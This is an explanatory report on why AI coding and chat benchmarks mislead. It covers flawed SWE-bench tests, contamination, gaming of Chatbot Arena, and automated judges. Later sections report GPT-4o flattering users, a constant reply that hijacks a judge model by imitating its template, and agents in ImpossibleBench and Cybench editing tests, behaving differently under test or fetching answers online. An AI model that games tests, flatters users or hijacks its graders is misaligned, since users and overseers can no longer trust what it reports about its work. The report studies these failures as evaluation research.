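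METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The reviewers knew that the patches had passed a test-based grader, but they lacked the automated checks they would normally have. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models because missing tests would normally count against a patch. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the percentages don't carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026.

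Even a maintainer's approval is an imperfect criterion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 merged changes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so maintainers couldn't have used them to tell whether the change worked.

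### Benchmarks with maintainers' standards built in

Expert reviews are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so some newer benchmarks use reviewers' standards that were written down in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

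The grading uses ordinary tests to check how the code behaves, and it limits how many files and lines a patch may touch. The agent must also write its own tests that fail on the old code. A language model adapts some of the benchmark's tests to the names used in the patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because a function has a different name. A judge model assesses code quality.

One task shows what this adds to ordinary tests. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the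 patch scores zero.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Among the eight models with published scores on both versions, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 11 points to 28. The two versions ranked 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, and the main change was that SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

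These scores don't measure the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that clears every blocker might score 70% because it misses some non-blockers, and no maintainer looks at the finished patch. The standard is also higher than the one projects have applied. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria are reasonable. The research group Epoch AI labels the earlier version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

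Other benchmarks rely on similar judgments. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), a judge model rates clarity, design and fit with the project from 0 to 2, where 0 means a problem serious enough to block a merge. Senior SWE-Bench reports a "tasteful solve rate", and Snorkel AI (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored 34.7%. Each had solved 33 tasks, but they had only 13 of these in common. A developer whose work resembles one kind of task could still have good reason to prefer one of the three models.

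### Tests that reject correct work

If a test demands something that the issue never mentions, a correct patch can fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

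- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with another function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One human fix had resolved three separate issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
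- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because o3, a strong model, often failed them, as one would expect if their tests were unfair. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, so the rate for all 500 would be 16.4% if none of the other 362 had flaws. The true rate may be higher, because the audit didn't cover tasks that o3 solved reliably. Their tests evidently accept at least one solution, but some may reject other valid solutions or accept wrong ones.

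Even 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated. OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers. Its finding is harder to reconcile with METR's check, in which only one task in 27 had tests that rejected valid work. But METR's sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

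Unfair tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. METR found a large net overestimate for the models it studied. For a model that solves nearly every fair task, unfair tasks would make up most of the remaining failures, and raising its score further would depend on guessing what the tests check.

### Models that already know the answers

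Guessing is easier for a model that has seen the solution. SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests are all public, and many developers train their models on open-source code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter of that name.

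OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out details the models shouldn't have known. Since GPT-5 knew the solutions, a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much of them. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a third, including line numbers. These cases show that all three models had learned some of the answers, but not how many.

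*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models by showing them only a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and the model could recall details of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. Recalling those details is stronger evidence of leakage than naming the right file, because a model may be able to infer which file needs changing from general knowledge of a project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but up to 53% for code outside the benchmark.

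How much recall raises scores is harder to measure, since a model that can recall a fix might have been able to write it anyway. Results from the testing company Vals AI imply that Claude Opus 5 solved about 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Even if it solved every other task, it must have passed more than 60 of the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI's reviewers had called those 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic, or the model often knew or guessed requirements that the issue left out.

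Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", describes a setup without network access or later versions of the code. Models therefore can't look up the fix during the test, but the setup doesn't remove what they learned in training. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark, compared the agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions and found little resemblance. That is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still have learned the idea behind a fix, or a function name that the tests require, and written the rest itself.

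### The move to SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But Pro's tasks also come from the history of existing projects, with tests that developers wrote to check one particular change.

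OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, following a July audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents investigated under a researcher's supervision and five engineers separately reviewed. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is a share of the whole public set, but it would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

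The audit found that some tasks could unfairly fail a solution because their tests were too strict or checked for things that the instructions left out, or because the instructions were misleading. In other tasks, the tests covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass, so correcting only the unfair failures would leave scores too high. The engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

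*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores to see whether any models change places. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit of the benchmark, the hidden requirements in its tests, the checks for leakage, and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

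### Whether AI saves developers time

A merged patch may still have taken longer to produce than it would have without AI. METR measured this directly in a randomized trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe in detail. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They then did the work, took it through the project's normal review, and recorded their time. The effect of AI is

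S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers had predicted −24%, and afterwards they believed it had been −20%. The measured effect was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% takes that into account.

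The best models at the time could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a reader of those scores would have expected AI to help. Several differences between the benchmark and the developers' work may explain why it didn't. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and had high standards, and much of the relevant knowledge wasn't written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code.

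METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports an effect on task time of −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both results suggest time savings, but neither rules out a slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks where AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR believes newer models speed developers up materially (*February 2026 progress report*,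 2026). That is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' own reports, and in the first trial their impressions were wrong by almost 40 percentage points.

Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks because they all had the same one. But the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task with a measurable result is closer to a benchmark than to the varied work in the earlier trials.

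## Preference votes and what users need

Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a letter, a plan or advice, can't be checked with an answer key or tests. Evaluators can instead show people two answers and ask which they prefer. This is closer to ordinary use than an exam is, because real users choose both the questions and the winners. But a vote only measures which answer somebody liked more when reading them, not whether that answer was true or whether acting on it did any good.

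### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organization LMSYS launched in 2023. The project later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

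The share of battles a model wins would be a poor score, since a model that met weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of battles. A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Arena converts the strengths to scores R on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

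P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of battles, and a lead of 10 points to winning 51.4%. Voters often choose models that are next to each other on the leaderboard at nearly equal rates.

Because the method gives each model a single strength score, it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, whatever people ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the Arena, points out that the prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired before the change keeps a score that reflects the old mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the rank of all four.

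Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) object in *Personalized Benchmarking* that a single ranking also averages over people who want different things. If 60% of voters like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, a model that writes long answers can rank first and still be the wrong choice for 40% of users.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had tuned the Arena version for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

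The organisers published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. The released model ranked 32nd when the organisers tested it.

The organisers said in their statement of 8 April, which Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that they would tighten their rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not forbidden customized versions and that Meta had labelled the variant "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions, and it denied having trained on test sets.

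The votes for the variant were real and Arena's program counted them correctly, but the score misled developers because they took it as a prediction about a model that nobody had voted on. The released model may not have been as weak as 32nd place suggests. The Decoder cautions that score differences were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 at release on a broader index of benchmarks.

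Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

### The best of several variants

Three weeks after the Maverick launch, a wider dispute began over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues. They combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had tested many variants on the Arena under false names and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 such variants on the main Arena in the month before Llama 4, and Google had 10 from January to March 2025. They found none from academic labs.

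Publishing only the best score inflates the result, as with the ten equally good models that each took a 1,000-item test. Variants of a model can also differ in quality, so part of the gain may be real. Suppose a company tests ten variants. Their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the limited number of votes adds noise with a standard deviation of another 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant appears to be

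1.54 × 14.1 ≈ 22 points

better than the average one. As in the example of regressional Goodhart, real differences and noise vary equally, so half of the lead, about 11 points, is real and half is luck. If Arena collects a new set of votes on the winner, the luck disappears and the real 11 points remain.

The proportions depend on how much the variants differ and how noisy the scores are:

| True spread | Noise | Apparent lead of the best of ten | Real part | Luck |
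|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 30 | 10 | 49 | 44 | 5 |

Noise of 10 points is realistic for a newly tested model. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with a margin of error of about 21 points each time. Four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company still gains from the noise if it can publish the higher of the two scores.

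The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave about 50 points for 20 variants, though another passage of their paper gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena objected that these figures depend on a variance the researchers chose. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

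LMArena's 11 points are about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 2.25 standard errors too high. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27. If noise had a standard deviation of 10, most of that gain would come from real differences between the variants. LMArena is therefore right that the error in the published score is small and temporary. But fresh votes don't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences, and a competitor that submits one model doesn't get that part.

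LMArena sees nothing wrong with the real part, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That argument holds if the variant voters prefer also serves users best. If the variants differ mainly in tone and formatting, the company has found the style that wins votes, and those 11 points measure only voters' taste.

A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of battles, which few users would notice, but it can move a model up many places on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model. The two versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

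LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work. The current rules still allow several private variants. Arena marks the winner's score as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release, which deals with the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring variant. It has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main proposal, which was to publish the score of every variant tested.

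### Training on the Arena's prompts

Companies with models on the Arena also receive the prompts that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately from those with only downloadable weights, and its two shares add up to 38.6%.

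The prompts are useful because many of them recur; 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. A judge model compares each answer with that of a fixed opponent, here Llama 3.1 8B.

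| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. If human voters reacted as the judge model did, the change would add about 200 points against this opponent, far more than picking the best variant could plausibly add.

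LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it has fixed prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation across many existing models doesn't show that training for one test raises scores on the other by the same amount. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with Arena-like prompts, but weak evidence of how many points a company would gain on the leaderboard. The flat MMLU scores don't show that the training was useless to users, because multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model has become better at writing letters or giving advice.

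### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors to the Arena tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for this. They added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The logarithm of A's odds of beating B becomes

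log odds = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength when both answers have the same style, each z is a difference in style, and each γ is the weight that voters give to it. For length, the difference is

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while one of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33. The same 20 extra tokens count for much more when both answers are short.

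Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. The Decoder found that the Maverick variant fell from second to fifth with the correction switched on.

A later Arena analysis added emoji and emotional tone as features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. With these features included, the Maverick variant and Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

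The correction can also remove too much. An answer that explains its reasoning is often longer and better, so the formula may attribute to length what voters liked about the explanation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and say that randomized trials would be needed to separate the two effects. Users also need some style, since a well-organized answer is easier to use. The corrected ranking suits someone who will extract facts from the answers with a program, but people who will read the answers may be better off with the uncorrected one.

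Arena has since used the same technique for other biases, adding a term for each. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, visitors voting in a new kind of battle in 2026 favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

### Errors that voters miss

Adjusting preference votes for style does not show whether the preferred answer was true. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can easily see that a response is short but will have trouble noticing a factual error.

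In July 2026 Arena published a direct comparison of preference and accuracy. Its software extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from the answers in past battles, and search agents estimated how likely each one was to be true. In ordinary text battles, an answer contained about five claims on average, and 87% of all claims were true. That works out to about two false claims for every three answers.

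Models' preference scores and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation. Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. As that weight increases, most top models lose points. OpenAI's models mostly rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's mostly fall or stay level. A buyer who cares about accuracy could therefore choose a different company from a buyer who relies on the votes alone.

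An answer with no checkable claims can't lose on factuality, so a model could get a good factuality score by saying little. Arena relies on human votes to penalize such answers, so neither score would be a good ranking by itself.

### Voters who become harder to please

Votes can change even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only battles between models with fixed versions, so the same pairs were compared repeatedly without either model changing. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

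Harder prompts don't appear to be the main cause. The increase was 1.57 points a month after controlling for language, difficulty and the course of the conversation, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. Among the same voters followed over time, it was 1.90 points a month. New voters in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than those who had arrived in 2023. The study identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. The data also don't include the prompts themselves, so the controls may have missed some change in what people asked.

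The order of the models was much more stable. Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model in the pair about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes.

The difference between level and rank also appears when people do the measuring. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% were in August 2024. A company that tracked only this share would conclude that AI had not improved, although a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to beat one from the beginning about 78% of the time. The same drift in people's judgments would make an unchanged product look worse each month.

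Chen, Zheng and Zhu also corrected for this drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the estimate from the model's results. This correction reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that collects ratings could do the same by keeping a few old, fixed models in its tests as a reference.

Stable rankings don't make small differences reliable. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place.

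In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to an opponent ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes a Bradley-Terry score in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a model is expected to win 95% of its battles against a weak opponent, one loss lowers its score 19 times as much as one win raises it.

The method searches for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team. The result therefore shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is wrong. By contrast, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. A buyer should treat models a few points apart as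 equal and choose between them on price or by testing them on their own tasks.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

A company's own users can mislead it in the same way that visitors to a public website can. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

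OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. The users seemed to like it.
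- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy as such.

None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it released the update.

The training and the A/B tests could both favor answers that agreed with users. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. In its early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and an A/B test that counts the same ratings will record an improvement. A larger A/B test would have increased confidence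 in the wrong result.

The ratings also came too early to reflect what users needed. A person told that a rash decision is brave may be pleased at first and regret the decision a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published no figures from the tests, and it doesn't know how much each change contributed. The episode is still strong evidence that metrics based on live user data can be misspecified, because OpenAI reversed a decision it had based on such data. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.

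### Measuring what users do

Evaluators can observe what people do with an answer instead of asking what they think of it. In June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard for agents that uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. A download is harder to win with flattery than a vote is, but evaluators need to check these signals too.

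One of them, steerability, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes and fixes nine of them, while another makes two and fixes one. The first scores 90% and the second 50%, although both leave one mistake unfixed and the second needs far fewer corrections. In September Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. Two weeks later it similarly changed a score for recovering from failed computer commands, which had given no credit to models whose commands didn't fail.

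## Benchmarks passed without doing the task

Collecting enough human votes on a new model can take weeks, so many evaluators have a judge model pick the winner instead. If the right answer has a fixed form, such as a hidden string that an agent must find, an ordinary program can grade it. Both kinds of grader can give high scores to models that haven't done the task, even when the scoring rule runs exactly as written.

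### From a judge's choices to a win rate

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the tested model answers 805 instructions, and so does a fixed opponent, a late-2023 version of GPT-4. A program puts the instruction and both answers into a template, labels the answers, and asks the judge which is better. The judge is the same version of GPT-4 as the opponent. If P is the probability that the judge gives to the tested model's label, the win rate is the average

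win rate = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₈₀₅) / 805

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three instructions, the win rate would be their average, 57%. Counting only which answer came out ahead would give two wins in three, or 67%. ArenaHard works similarly, while in MT-Bench the judge rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested these three benchmarks with a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every prompt. Replies containing self-praise or a request for a win scored less than 1% on AlpacaEval. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own template did far better, because the judge treated text inside the reply as the comparison it was supposed to make. The team improved this reply with an automated search that used public instructions instead of the benchmarks' own prompts.

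| Benchmark | Best verified model, before October 2024 | Constant reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 51.3% | 76.9% |
| ArenaHard | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench | 8.96 | 9.55 |

A human voter would not have picked the constant reply. The judge also tended to favor whichever answer came first. Evaluators can usually cancel this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but Zheng and colleagues designed their reply to win in either position.

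This deliberate attack shows that a benchmark can correlate well with Chatbot Arena on honest entries and still be gamed by a dishonest one. It doesn't show that the benchmarks ranked ordinary models wrongly, since their rankings correlated closely with Chatbot Arena's. A developer can also gain points less obviously by training on prompts like those in the test, which more than doubled one model's win rate on ArenaHard.

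### AlpacaEval's length correction

Judge models, like human voters, tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a length-controlled win rate to AlpacaEval in 2024. It works much like Arena's style correction but corrects only for length. The method fits a formula to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

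Suppose a model's log odds of winning are 0.8, and 0.5 of that comes from writing longer answers. Its uncorrected win rate is 69%. Removing the length contribution lowers the log odds to 0.3 and the win rate to 57%.

A model with short answers gains from the same correction. Before the automated search, the constant reply's win rate was 59.5% uncorrected and 76.8% corrected, roughly the effect of adding 0.8 to its log odds. This increase would be fair for a good answer that the judge undervalued because it was brief, but the formula can't detect that the constant reply was brief because it didn't answer anything.

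### Tests that no correct program can pass

Evaluators now also use judge models to read the records of agents' work, which can run to hundreds of messages, and flag cheating. To measure how much a judge misses, they need cases where they already know the agent cheated.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. If the description of a function implies that an input of 2 should give 4, the altered test might require 5, or require both 4 and 5. The agents could see and edit the tests but were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A correct program therefore fails, and an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the team also checked that neither the original human fix nor the unchanged code could pass.

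GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running.

Small changes in the setup had large effects:

- On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under one set of instructions. When the instructions told it to stop and report faulty tests, that fell to 1%.
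- On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, an option to hand the task back to a person cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.
- Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

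These rates describe what agents do when honest work can't succeed. They don't measure what share of an ordinary score comes from shortcuts, because an agent that can solve a task has less reason to look for one. Some tests in the real SWE-bench check for behavior that the task description never mentions, so an agent that adapts its code to a visible test may be doing what the project wants. Doing so in ImpossibleBench is clearly wrong, because the instructions gave the description priority over the tests.

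Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants detectable shortcuts in a benchmark of command-line tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can record when an agent uses one.

Zhong and colleagues used their confirmed cases of cheating to test judge models. The judges caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. A 2026 audit by the security company Dreadnode found that a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to overlook cheating in records of more than 100 messages. Cheating rates measured by a judge alone are therefore probably too low for long tasks, which most resemble real work.

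### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the agent must break into a system or decode some material to find a secret string called a flag. Many of these puzzles have published solutions, and the agents could search the web.

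Each model attempted each task once under each of three conditions, producing 1,518 records. In one condition, the instructions didn't mention cheating. In another, they told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution online. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A judge model read each record, a program searched it for suspicious commands, the judge reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained. The team excluded one model's 23 records under the standard instruction because the model had barely attempted the tasks, leaving 1,495.

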